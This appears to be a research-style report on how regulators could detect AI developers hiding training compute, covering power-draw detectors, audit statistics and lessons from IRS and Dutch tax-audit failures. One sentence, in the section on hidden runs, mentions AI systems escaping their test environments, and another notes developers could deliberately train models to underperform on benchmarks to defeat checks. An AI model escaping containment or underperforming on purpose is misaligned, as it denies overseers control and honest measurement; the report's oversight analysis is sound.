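In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. A detector trained on readings from the chip's permitted activities, answering users' questions and sitting idle, flagged readings that looked different. It wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of five-second readings taken while the chip was generating text and 0.1 percent of those taken while it was idle.

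The detector raised an alarm only after flagging three of five consecutive readings. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That would be almost three a day for a single chip, although one alarm is too few to estimate a rate. The false alarm happened while the chip was idle. Each reading overlapped most of the previous one, so the errors were not independent. If they had been, the chance of an alarm while the chip was idle would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

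Kimpson then left idle periods out of the recordings of permitted work. The detector's alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so waiting for three flags made almost no difference. The alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 training episodes, so it no longer helped inspectors tell when training began.

If a regulator raises the alarm threshold until the false alarms stop, the detector may stop catching training too. In another version of the experiment, Kimpson used recordings of the idle chip to set the threshold but did not teach the detector that idling was permitted. The false alarms disappeared, but the detector missed all 188 training episodes. Inspectors can check whether a detector still works by running some training themselves. In this check, the working detector flagged all the known training, while the one that had missed every episode flagged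 only 0.17 percent.

Harmless jobs can cause most alarms without adding much work for investigators. Suppose 10 of the 500 sites run a job every day that resembles training. They would cause 3,650 alarms a year, 20 times as many as random errors would, but investigators would have only 10 sites to explain. The regulator should therefore count unexplained sites rather than alarms. It would also need to recheck explained sites from time to time, in case a developer uses an accepted explanation to hide a training run.

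### Has anyone hidden a run?

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly confirmed that a developer concealed a reportable training run or failed to send a required compute notice. The European Commission's help page on enforcement of the AI Act mentions no missed notice. The closest public cases concern other rules:

- A watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). The group claimed that OpenAI had not followed its own safety commitments, not that it had hidden the model or its training.
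- A White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The accusation concerns export controls and the terms of use of US models, not a duty to report training compute.
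- Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found signs that Moonshot and three other Chinese companies had used restricted chips to create six models. The analysis does not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them, or whether anyone broke the law.

The chip analysis is the strongest technical evidence of the three, and it accounts well for repeated testing. A model's published parameters can retain traces of the random numbers its developer started with, and different chips produce those numbers in different ways. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations for a match, measuring in sigma how far each result stood out from random variation. In a search that large, the best match should reach about 8 sigma by luck alone. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385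 sigma.

The method also identified the right type of chip for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, though that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. It doesn't measure the amount of training. For example, the analysis estimates that Kimi K3 needed between 1,000 and 8,000 Blackwell chips, a range too wide to settle a dispute about a compute threshold.

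The closest thing to a measured non-filing rate comes from another EU rule, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that researchers found 39 summaries and judged that 20 models had none. That suggests a non-filing rate of about a third, but the figure is rough because one summary can cover several models. The researchers also had trouble finding some summaries and may have missed others. OpenAI might not need a separate summary for one of the models they counted.

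This rate suggests that a regulator should not assume nearly every AI developer files what the law requires. But it does not apply to hidden training runs. Anyone can notice a missing public summary, so a developer gains little secrecy by not publishing one, and the omission may be due to confusion or neglect.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that runs are rarely hidden. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, makes a similar point about AI systems that escaped their test environments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed such incidents, but other developers may also have had some.

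Random audits would provide much better evidence about the base rate. If a regulator audited 50 randomly chosen filings and found no violations, it could be 95 percent confident that the base rate was below about 6 percent. If each audit had only a 50 percent chance of detecting an existing violation, the limit would be about 12 percent. No regulator is known to have done this, so the 1 percent base rate in the examples is an assumption, and the true rate could be zero or several times higher.

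### Honest disagreements about compute

The base rate also depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 4 × 10^24 to generate training data with an older model. The training run alone is below the EU threshold, but including the compute used to generate the data brings the total to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer has to notify the Commission.

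Erben and colleagues point out that "cumulative" compute, the AI Act's term for the total, needs clarification. They suggest counting all computation that directly contributes to changes in the released model's parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. This test can still be hard to apply. A developer that updates a model every few weeks may find it hard to say when the updates have produced a new model. Some training methods also have a model produce many answers and learn from the best, so the same computation both uses the model and helps train it.

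Suppose 2 of 200 filings conceal compute and another 10 leave out generated data because of an honest disagreement. The base rate is then 1 percent for concealment but 6 percent for figures that are too low. If the score from the earlier example flags both kinds of low figure equally well, it would flag 9.6 low figures and 18.8 correct ones, for a precision of about 34 percent. But only 1.6 of the 28.4 flags, or about 6 percent, would be for concealment.

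Auditors should therefore record the two results separately. If they label all 12 cases as violations and the regulator uses the results to improve its score, the new score may mainly flag developers who count differently. One useful sign is whether the developer disclosed what it left out. The regulator can disagree with and correct a total that the developer marked "excluding generated data", but it can't do so if the developer deleted the training run's logs. A missing item could still be a mistake, so it does not prove intent on its own.

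### Combining two signals

Two weak signals can be much stronger together if innocent developers rarely trigger both. The calculation is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds of a violation are 1 to 99. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio:

Likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

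Odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a regulator compares two compute estimates from each filing and flags large gaps. If this check has the same error rates as the score in the earlier example, it flags 80 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant developers. Its likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8, so a flag raises the odds of a violation from 1:99 to 8:99, or 7.5 percent. The regulator then checks whether the model's benchmark scores are too high for its reported compute. If this second check flags 60 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant developers, its likelihood ratio is 12. If the two checks' errors are independent, both flags together raise the odds to 96:99, or about 49 percent.

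All these rates are assumptions. Among 200 filings, an average of 0.96 violators and 0.99 compliant developers would fail both checks. Flagging only those developers would reduce false alarms from almost 20 to about one, but the regulator would catch only 48 percent of violators instead of 80 percent. If it investigated every developer that failed either check, it would catch 92 percent of violators, but only 6 percent of its flags would be correct.

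A passed check is also evidence. If a filing has a large gap but normal benchmark scores, the chance of a violation drops from 7.5 to 3.3 percent. A regulator that counted only failed checks would overestimate the risk.

The two checks might not be independent. For example, the way developers train reasoning models can create an innocent gap between the estimates and also raise benchmark scores. In the next table, the benchmark check still flags 5 percent of all compliant developers, but more of those it flags have already failed the gap check.

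| Compliant developers with a gap that also fail the benchmark check | False alarms on both checks, per 200 filings | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 1 | 49% |
| 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 50% (every benchmark false alarm is on a filing with a gap) | 10 | 9% |

In the last case, the benchmark check adds almost nothing, because it mostly repeats the gap check's mistakes. To measure the overlap, the regulator would need to run both checks on developers it already knows to be compliant. It could also choose signals with less in common, such as benchmark scores and a cloud provider's bill. But even different kinds of evidence may not be independent, since a whistleblower may have become suspicious only after seeing the same benchmark scores.

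A developer that knows about both checks can also defeat them deliberately, by reporting figures that agree and training its model to do badly on the benchmarks. If the regulator measured each check's sensitivity on careless filers, it will overestimate its chance of catching a careful one. If a careful violator is just as likely as an honest developer to fail each check, both likelihood ratios are 1, and two flags leave the odds of a violation unchanged.

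Even with independent signals, precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is unknown. With both flags, precision would be 9 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent, 49 percent at 1 percent, and 83 percent at 5 percent.

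## What does a wrong flag cost, and who pays?

A wrong flag does little harm if it leads to a letter but a great deal if it leads to an inspection, so how precise a score needs to be depends on what the regulator does with its flags. Much of the harm falls on the people and firms under scrutiny. Black taxpayers bore a disproportionate share of it in US tax audits, and the Dutch tax office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Large AI developers can cope with an inquiry more easily than a family can, but smaller developers may find it hard.

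### When is a check worth making?

A check is worth making when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

Chance of a violation > cost of the check ÷ value of finding a violation

Suppose that finding a hidden training run is worth €10 million, a letter costs €20,000 to write and answer, and an inspection costs €2 million. The letter breaks even if the chance of a violation is 0.2 percent, and the inspection breaks even at 20 percent. In the earlier example, with a 1 percent base rate, the score's flags were right 7.5 percent of the time, which is enough to justify the letter but not the inspection.

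The value of finding a violation is hard to estimate. It includes the harm that the regulator prevents by bringing the model under the rules and the deterrent effect on other developers, but not the fine, which only moves money from the developer to the state. Someone who thinks a hidden run could be very dangerous might put the value at €100 million. The inspection would then break even at 2 percent, and the same flag would justify it. The regulator should therefore settle on a value before it knows which developer is involved. The rule also assumes that a check always finds an existing violation. If inspectors would find only 60 percent of hidden runs, the €2 million inspection would break even at 33 percent.

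The cost should include what the developer spends. Suppose the regulator pays €500,000 of the €2 million, and the developer spends the rest on lawyers and engineers' time. A regulator that counted only its own share would think the inspection broke even at 5 percent and would inspect after every flag, even though each inspection would produce an average benefit of €750,000 at a total cost of €2 million.

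### From a letter to a site visit

A regulator can start with the cheapest check and go further only if the result leaves serious doubt. In the table, finding a violation is assumed to be worth €10 million, and the costs include both sides' spending.

| Step | Assumed cost | Break-even chance of a violation | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | €20,000 | 0.2% | Whether there is a simple explanation, such as a copying error |
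| Documents | €100,000 | 1% | Whether training logs and cloud bills support the explanation |
| Interviews | €300,000 | 3% | Why records are missing or disagree |
| Access to the model | €1 million | 10% | Whether the model's abilities fit its reported compute |
| Site visit | €2 million | 20% | Whether the chips and stored records match the filing |

In the earlier example, the score flagged about 21.4 of 200 filings, of which 1.6 were violations. Inspecting every flagged developer would cost €42.8 million and find violations worth €16 million. Suppose the regulator writes to them first, and that 80 percent of the compliant developers and 10 percent of the violators give a satisfactory answer. About 5.4 developers would remain, and about 27 percent of them would be violators. The letters and 5.4 inspections would cost about €11.2 million and find violations worth €14.4 million.

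At 27 percent, a site visit is better than doing nothing, but asking for documents first may still be better. The order of steps can also depend on what the regulator needs to know. Access to the model shows what it can do, so a regulator that only needs to know how many chips ran for how long might skip it. In the EU, a site visit might require the developer's consent or a new law.

A serious drawback of starting with a letter is that it warns a dishonest developer. The regulator could use the same letter to order the developer to preserve its records. If an engineer has already named the cluster and the dates, demanding the logs immediately may be safer.

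### What the score is built to find

Tax audits show how the choice of target affects who bears the burden. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the study estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighborhoods and checked the method against a sample of people who had stated their race. It found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

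Much of the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. It still audited Black claimants more often than other claimants who had under-reported similar amounts of tax, so differences in under-reporting did not explain the gap.

The researchers then used random audits, which had revealed the errors on each return, to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of EITC returns to audit.

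| How returns are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Model that predicts overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Model that predicts all under-reported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Perfect knowledge of all under-reported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main program for selecting these returns looked for people who had overclaimed credits. These errors often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, and they were more common on Black taxpayers' returns. One likely reason is that the rules often prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest amounts of missing tax came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and few of them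 were Black.

Measuring precision, the share of selected returns that contained under-reported tax, would not have revealed the problem. It was about 90 percent for both models in the simulation, even though they selected very different people. The returns selected by the model designed to find all under-reported tax also had more of it, an average of $10,164 per return compared with $5,952 for the other model. Many audits of Black taxpayers therefore found real errors, but the IRS was using them to pursue smaller sums.

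Missing data probably made the disparity worse. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is a child's parent, and the father's details were missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers. This may help explain why the model that predicted overclaimed credits produced a larger disparity than perfect knowledge of the same errors would have.

The IRS also had a practical reason to prefer the smaller cases. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If a successful $23 audit recovers $6,000, it breaks even when the chance of an error is about 0.4 percent. But this leaves out the cost to the family, whose refund the IRS usually freezes until the audit ends. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) reports that 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by the main program in fiscal years 2017 through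 2022 closed because the taxpayer did not respond. The IRS counted these as successful audits, although some of the taxpayers were probably entitled to the money. IRS research also found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond.

### How the IRS responded

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face higher audit rates. That September, the IRS (2023) promised to audit far fewer claims for credits such as the EITC and to change how it chose which ones to audit. It had already adjusted how its risk score used information about where children live.

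New EITC audits fell 53 percent in the following fiscal year, from 183,607 to 86,521, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two pilots, one focused on business expenses.

Cutting the number of audits spares many people but does not change which claimants the IRS is most likely to choose. The new scoring model might change that, but in its pilot it still selected many cases that ended without an adequate reply. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity, so it would be hard to tell whether the changes had worked. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. After the IRS reported on its progress in January 2025, GAO still listed all six of its 2024 recommendations as open.

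### When officials treat a flag as proof

The Dutch tax office used a risk classification model to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen (DutchNews.nl, 2021), whereas the IRS did not use race to select returns.

The score helped decide which parents a civil servant would check. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analyzed all applications from 2014 and 2018. It found that the tax office was up to twice as likely, on average, to take supervisory action against parents of foreign descent, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022).

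What happened after selection caused the worst harm. Amnesty International concluded that the Dutch tax office had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, of fraud. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

The tax office also kept a blacklist of people it suspected of fraud. According to a press article archived by the AI Incident Database, the list included both credible and unsubstantiated signals, and people could not find out why they were on it or defend themselves. Techzine's *AP fines Dutch tax administration for ‘unprecedented’ GDPR violation* adds that the office typically refused to let people on the list pay tax debts in installments, an option normally open to others. The office therefore punished people before anyone had shown they had done anything wrong.

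Being on the blacklist also raised a parent's risk score in the childcare system, so the same unproven suspicion could count twice. Suppose 1 percent of applicants commit fraud, and a certain kind of rumor is three times as common about them as about honest applicants. Such a rumor raises the estimated chance that an applicant committed fraud from 1 percent to about 3 percent. If the office enters the same rumor in two databases and treats the entries as independent evidence, the estimate rises to about 8 percent.

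The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €3.7 million over the blacklist of 270,000 people (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). That is less than €14 per person. The authority had already fined the office €2.75 million for using childcare applicants' dual nationality, which it called unlawful and discriminatory (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*).

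### Which harms could affect AI developers?

A wrong flag would do less financial harm to a large AI developer than to a low-income family. A €2 million inspection would cost a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover 0.02 percent of that turnover, even if it paid the whole bill. If a family that earns $25,000 a year has a $5,000 refund frozen, it must wait for money equal to a fifth of its annual income, which it may need for rent. This difference is a good reason to accept more false alarms among large developers than a benefits agency should accept among parents.

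The argument is weaker for a start-up with €50 million in turnover, because the same inspection would cost it 4 percent of that. It also fails if the inquiry delays a release. In the earlier example, a one-month delay cost the €10 billion developer about €42 million, more than 20 times the cost of the inspection. If a violation is valued at €10 million, no flag could justify that delay, however strong the evidence. The regulator should therefore let a release go ahead during an inquiry unless it has reason to think the model itself is dangerous.

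A wrong flag could also expose a developer's trade secrets. Training logs can reveal how the developer designed its model, which data it used and when it plans to release the next one. A competitor could profit from these details even if the inquiry found nothing wrong. The EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, but hackers could still steal logs that the regulator holds. The regulator could reduce this risk by reading logs on the developer's premises and taking away only the figures it needs to calculate compute.

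The burden may also fall unevenly, for reasons similar to those in the tax cases:

- **Small developers** may make more paperwork mistakes because they have fewer compliance staff. A score that predicts any error in a filing would tend to select them, while one that predicts the amount of missing compute would put more weight on large developers.
- **Foreign developers** may have cloud providers that do not answer the regulator's questions. If the score treats a missing confirmation as suspicious, it could penalize them much as missing birth records may have penalized Black taxpayers.
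- **Open-weight developers**, which publish their models' parameters, give outsiders more to examine. Unemployment Labs could look for traces of restricted chips because the parameters were public. A developer that kept its parameters private could do the same thing with less risk of a flag.

A developer's home country may still matter, for example if its government blocks access to records. But the regulator should then score the lack of access itself, so that a foreign developer that opens its records does not keep a higher score because of its nationality.

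Political favoritism is a risk even if the score is accurate. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) argues that the US is politicizing a tax system that had been neutral and nonpartisan. An AI regulator would be easier to misuse than a tax agency in one respect, because officials would know every large developer by name. They could pick a company that had criticized the government and search its filings for an inconsistency, or ignore a flag on a company with powerful friends. To make this harder, the regulator could fix its criteria before filings arrive and record a reason whenever officials open a case without a flag or close one without asking questions.

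### Safeguards for flagged developers

The regulator's first letter should tell a developer why it was flagged. For example, it could say that the compute estimated from hardware records is 5.5 times the compute estimated from the model's size and training data. This gives an honest developer a specific discrepancy to explain without revealing the score's weights. The regulator may have to withhold some details to protect a whistleblower, but it can still say which training run it is asking about.

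The developer needs a fair chance to answer before the regulator takes a more intrusive step or announces its suspicions. Under the EU AI Act, a formal request must state its purpose, and the Commission must hear the provider before it imposes a fine. But a flag can do harm long before a fine, for example if customers learn of it. If the developer does not reply, the regulator can send a formal demand, but it should record the case as unanswered, not as a violation. If the answer resolves the question, the regulator should record that, so that the old flag does not raise the developer's risk score the next year.

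A person should decide whether to act on a flag, but the Dutch case shows that this is not enough. Civil servants checked the applications that the model had selected, and the tax office still made false accusations on a huge scale. A reviewer needs the time and authority to reject a flag, and should read the evidence before seeing the score. For burdensome steps such as a site visit, a second official who did not work on the case could review the decision.

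The regulator should publish how often its flags are wrong. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate its no-change rate with and without cases that ended because the taxpayer did not reply or sent insufficient evidence. An AI regulator could similarly publish separate counts of correct filings, honest disagreements about what to count, concealed compute and unanswered letters. It should also report results by type of developer, because an overall error rate can hide disparities like the one Elzayn and colleagues found.

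One year's figures would reveal only large disparities. Suppose open-weight developers submit 40 of 200 filings, and the score flags 21 of the 200. If the score treated all developers alike, about four of the flags would fall on open-weight developers. But seven or more would fall on them by chance in roughly one year in ten, so the regulator would usually need several years of results to distinguish bias from chance.

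## With a few dozen frontier developers, can a score be trained and is one needed?

A regulator overseeing a few dozen developers will probably never audit enough filings to train a score like DIF. It also has little need for one, because it can run at least a basic check on every developer. Bank supervisors and some tax agencies already keep their largest firms under regular review instead of picking a few to audit. Scores could still help if a regulator has to choose among thousands of cloud accounts and training runs.

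The number of frontier developers depends on how the law defines them. The AI Office questioned more than 30 companies in August 2026, and the examples below assume 40.

### Too few violations to learn from

To train a score, a regulator needs examples of filings that turned out to be wrong. Suppose it wants 50 examples, 40 developers each file once a year, and 5 percent of filings conceal compute. Even if the regulator audited every filing and never missed a violation, it would need 25 years to collect them, or 125 years if only 1 percent of filings concealed compute.

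When a score is trained on few cases, a coincidence can easily look like a warning sign. Suppose the regulator has audited all 40 developers, found two violators, and recorded 100 traits unrelated to violations, such as renting chips from a particular cloud company. Each trait applies to four developers. The chance that any one trait applies to both violators by luck is only 0.8 percent, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does is about 54 percent. A score based on that trait would seem excellent because it would flag both violators and only two honest developers, but it would do no better than chance the next year.

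### Biased lessons from past audits

A regulator's past audits can also mislead it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses "selective labels", a bias that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. A tax agency, for example, knows what was wrong only with the returns it audited. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing, medical testing, hiring and credit among the fields with this problem.

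The bias can even make a model count a good sign as a bad one. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how this can happen when a model predicts heart disease from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Doctors may order a definitive test for a patient with a normal ECG because something else worries them. If they are often right, a model trained only on tested patients may link normal ECGs with higher risk, even though the link does not hold for untested patients.

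An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose it audits ten developers because their compute figures look odd, and finds two violators. It audits three more, whose figures look normal, only because employees sent tips, and finds two violators there as well. The violation rate is 20 percent among developers with odd figures and 67 percent among those with normal ones, so a score trained on these 13 audits would rate developers with normal figures as riskier.

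Statisticians can sometimes repair such a sample. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a method for correcting a set of audits that covered economic sectors unevenly, by dropping some of the audited cases and adding new ones until the sample looks more like the whole population. With 40 developers, however, dropping many cases would leave a regulator with too little data. De-Arteaga and colleagues also warn that standard corrections often fail, even when the data include everything that influenced the original decisions. If a regulator has never audited an open-weight developer, for example, reweighting its other audits won't show what it would have found.

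### Patterns that go out of date

Collecting cases for 25 years would not help much anyway, because the early ones would no longer resemble current filings. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a typical run would be 64 to 125 times larger after three years. Almost every new filing would then be an outlier relative to the older filings used to train the score.

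Ratios stay useful longer than raw amounts. A fivefold gap between two estimates of the same run is worth asking about whether the run used 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. But even ratios can become misleading when training methods change. The simple formula based on parameters and tokens leaves out much of the compute that developers now use to train reasoning models, so an old cutoff for suspicious gaps could flag many honest filings.

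### Catching violators while measuring the base rate

Tax agencies avoid some of these problems by keeping random audits separate from targeted ones. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested whether one set of audits could both find unpaid tax and estimate the total amount. The team, which included IRS staff, treated random audits of returns for 2006 through 2014 as the whole population, so they knew the true total and could compare each estimate with it.

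In the simulation, the agency could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year and learned the results a year later. It chose returns at random for the first two years. After that, a model used 500 items from each return to predict how much tax an audit would add. A "greedy" agency audited the returns with the highest predictions.

The researchers also designed a weighted lottery called adaptive bin sampling. It groups returns with similar predictions into bins, draws more often from the riskier bins, and picks returns at random within each bin. Because the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can correct for the uneven odds by counting a return that had a 1 in 50 chance as 50 returns and one that had a 1 in 2 chance as two.

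| How the agency chose returns | Tax found | Average error in estimated total | Spread of the estimates | No-change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy, with 10% at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection found the most money, though its lead over the other two targeted methods was within the margin of error. Its estimate of total unpaid tax was off by 16.4 percent on average across 20 simulations, because the agency had to estimate the errors on unaudited returns with a model trained mostly on suspicious ones. Choosing a tenth of the audits at random cut this bias by more than half and cost little revenue.

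Adaptive bin sampling was almost exactly right on average, but any single estimate could easily be a third too high or too low, as the spread in the table shows. An agency that needs a reliable figure every year might prefer a method with a small, steady bias, but Henderson and colleagues argue that most public bodies should accept only methods that guarantee an unbiased estimate. The simulation treated the random audit results as correct, although auditors miss some hidden income.

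None of these methods would work well with 40 developers. The simulated agency began with 1,200 random audits, 30 times the number of developers, and the researchers still considered their data too limited for neural networks. Randomly auditing 10 percent of developers would mean four audits a year. If two of the 40 were hiding runs, those audits would include at least one of the two only 19 percent of the time. An agency should still keep some random checks and record their results separately.

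### A checklist instead of a score

Experts can write a checklist without any past violations. For compute filings, it might ask:

- Do two estimates of the same run differ by more than a factor of two?
- Is the reported compute just below a legal threshold?
- Does the developer have far more chips than its reported runs and services would need?
- Has a cloud provider confirmed the number of chips and the dates?
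- Are any training logs missing?

A regulator could use this list immediately, explain it to developers, and revise it when training methods change. But nobody knows how much weight each answer deserves, and experts can list only the tricks they have thought of. The regulator could test the list by asking engineers to write 20 filings that hide a run, mixing them with honest filings, and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would show only how well the list works against tricks those engineers could invent.

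With 40 developers, the regulator can check every one, so it doesn't need the checklist to decide whom to check. It can use the answers to decide which developers to investigate further.

### What checking 30 of 40 developers proves

Checking most of a small group says much more than checking the same number of firms in a large one. Suppose a regulator checks 30 of the 40 developers, chosen at random, and never misses a violation in a firm it checks. If one developer is hiding a run, the regulator misses it only if that developer is among the ten left out, which happens 25 percent of the time. With more violators, it misses all of them only if every one is among the ten:

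Two violators: 10/40 × 9/39 = 5.8%

Three violators: 10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38 = 1.2%

If all 30 checks find no hidden runs, the regulator can be fairly confident that no more than one or two developers are hiding them. If it had checked 30 firms out of 10,000 with the same result, there could still be about 950 violators.

Real checks sometimes miss violations, so the next table shows the chance of missing every violator if each check has a 60 percent chance of finding an existing violation.

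| Hidden violators | 30 perfect checks | 30 checks that find 60% | 40 checks that find 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Two | 5.8% | 30% | 16% |
| Three | 1.2% | 16% | 6.4% |

Thirty perfect checks do better than 40 mediocre ones in every row of the table, so a regulator with spare staff may gain more by improving its checks than by extending them to the last ten developers.

The table also assumes that each check succeeds or fails independently. If three developers hide runs on chips they own and the check relies on cloud bills, it will probably miss all three. The calculation is also unreliable if the regulator leaves the ten hardest cases until last, because those may include the violators. The regulator could reduce this problem by always including the ten developers it left out the year before.

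### How agencies treat their largest firms

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, gives each of the country's roughly 2,000 largest business groups a compliance manager. According to *Taxing large businesses* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, each manager handles 12 groups on average, and HMRC is investigating about half of all the groups at any time. Managers rate each group's risk. In March 2025, 1,084 groups were low risk, 588 moderate, 94 moderate-high and 10 high. The rating affects how much scrutiny a group receives, but even low-risk groups have a manager.

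Outside large business groups, HMRC finds most cases by analyzing large datasets. This works less well for large groups, which average about 50 companies each. In 2024–25, a third of HMRC's new investigations into these groups began when the business disclosed an issue itself, and 19 percent came from managers' risk reviews. Data analysis still contributed to about a quarter of the tax that HMRC's large-business staff collected or protected.

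Thirty percent of the large-business investigations that closed that year produced no extra tax, compared with 46 percent of investigations of wealthy individuals a year earlier. But HMRC has not reviewed its unproductive large-business investigations for lessons since 2013–14. The National Audit Office also points out that the tax HMRC recovers doesn't measure how much risk it fails to tackle.

HMRC estimates that half of the tax missing from large businesses comes from disagreements about what the law means, and only 2 percent from evasion. If AI developers are similar, most wrong compute figures will come from disagreements about what to count. A manager who knows the company can settle those in a meeting, whereas a score might flag them all as concealment.

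US practice is less uniform. The IRS audited 71.6 percent of the returns that corporations with at least $20 billion in assets filed for tax year 2015, but only about half that share for 2021. In fiscal year 2025, the agency closed 281 audits of corporations this large, which made up less than 4 percent of its corporate audits but produced 72 percent of the additional tax it recommended for corporations. These figures come from *Corporate Audits Remain High-Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts and Smaller Year-End Workforce* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. More than 100 companies also take part in a program that the IRS (2025) describes as resolving issues with large corporations before they file.

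Large partnerships are a counterexample, since the IRS picked only 82 of them for the special project described earlier. TIGTA reports that the unit that handles partnerships had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. A lack of staff can therefore lead an agency to select which firms to audit, even when the firms are few and the sums are huge.

Bank supervisors come closest to checking everyone. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* counts 8 US banking groups that are critical to the global financial system and 33 other large or foreign ones, compared with 3,316 community banking organizations. Federal Reserve staff monitor the large institutions continuously and typically examine each several times a year. But since 2026 the Federal Reserve has included only selected large banks in some reviews that used to cover nearly all of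 them, and the European Central Bank (ECB) now spreads much of its assessment of each major bank over several years.

Constant supervision also fails if nobody follows up. Silicon Valley Bank had a dedicated supervisory team and still collapsed in 2023. Congress later asked whether the bank had fixed the problems that supervisors had found. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) examined six findings from reviews that compared several banks. For five of them, staff took several months to confirm that the bank had fixed the problem.

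These systems need a lot of staff. HMRC's large-business directorate has about 2,500, or 1.25 per group. The AI Office's safety unit would have about one per developer to cover all its duties. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves in industries with severe risks and a few dominant firms. The study suggests that auditing advanced AI could take hundreds of public employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US. This is a rough estimate, and the study did not measure which systems worked best.

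### Choosing among runs, clusters and accounts

The population is larger if the regulator counts models instead of companies. Kumar and Manning put the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025. They forecast 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They expect the number trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to grow from 2 to between 45 and 148. Some of these models will fall outside EU or US law, and the forecast excludes models that developers never release.

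Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies fewer than 40 new models a year above 10^25 FLOP on average, which a well-staffed regulator could still check individually. A moving threshold would make this easier. If the law covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, they expect it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer might not know whether its own run qualified, because a competitor could keep the largest run secret.

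Checking every computing job would be much harder. Suppose each of the 40 developers runs 500 large jobs a year, or 20,000 in total, and inspectors can examine 400. If a developer disguises a training run as one job, a random draw has a 2 percent chance of picking it. But long runs often stop and restart. If the hidden run appears in the records as 50 separate jobs, the draw has a 64 percent chance of including at least one of them.

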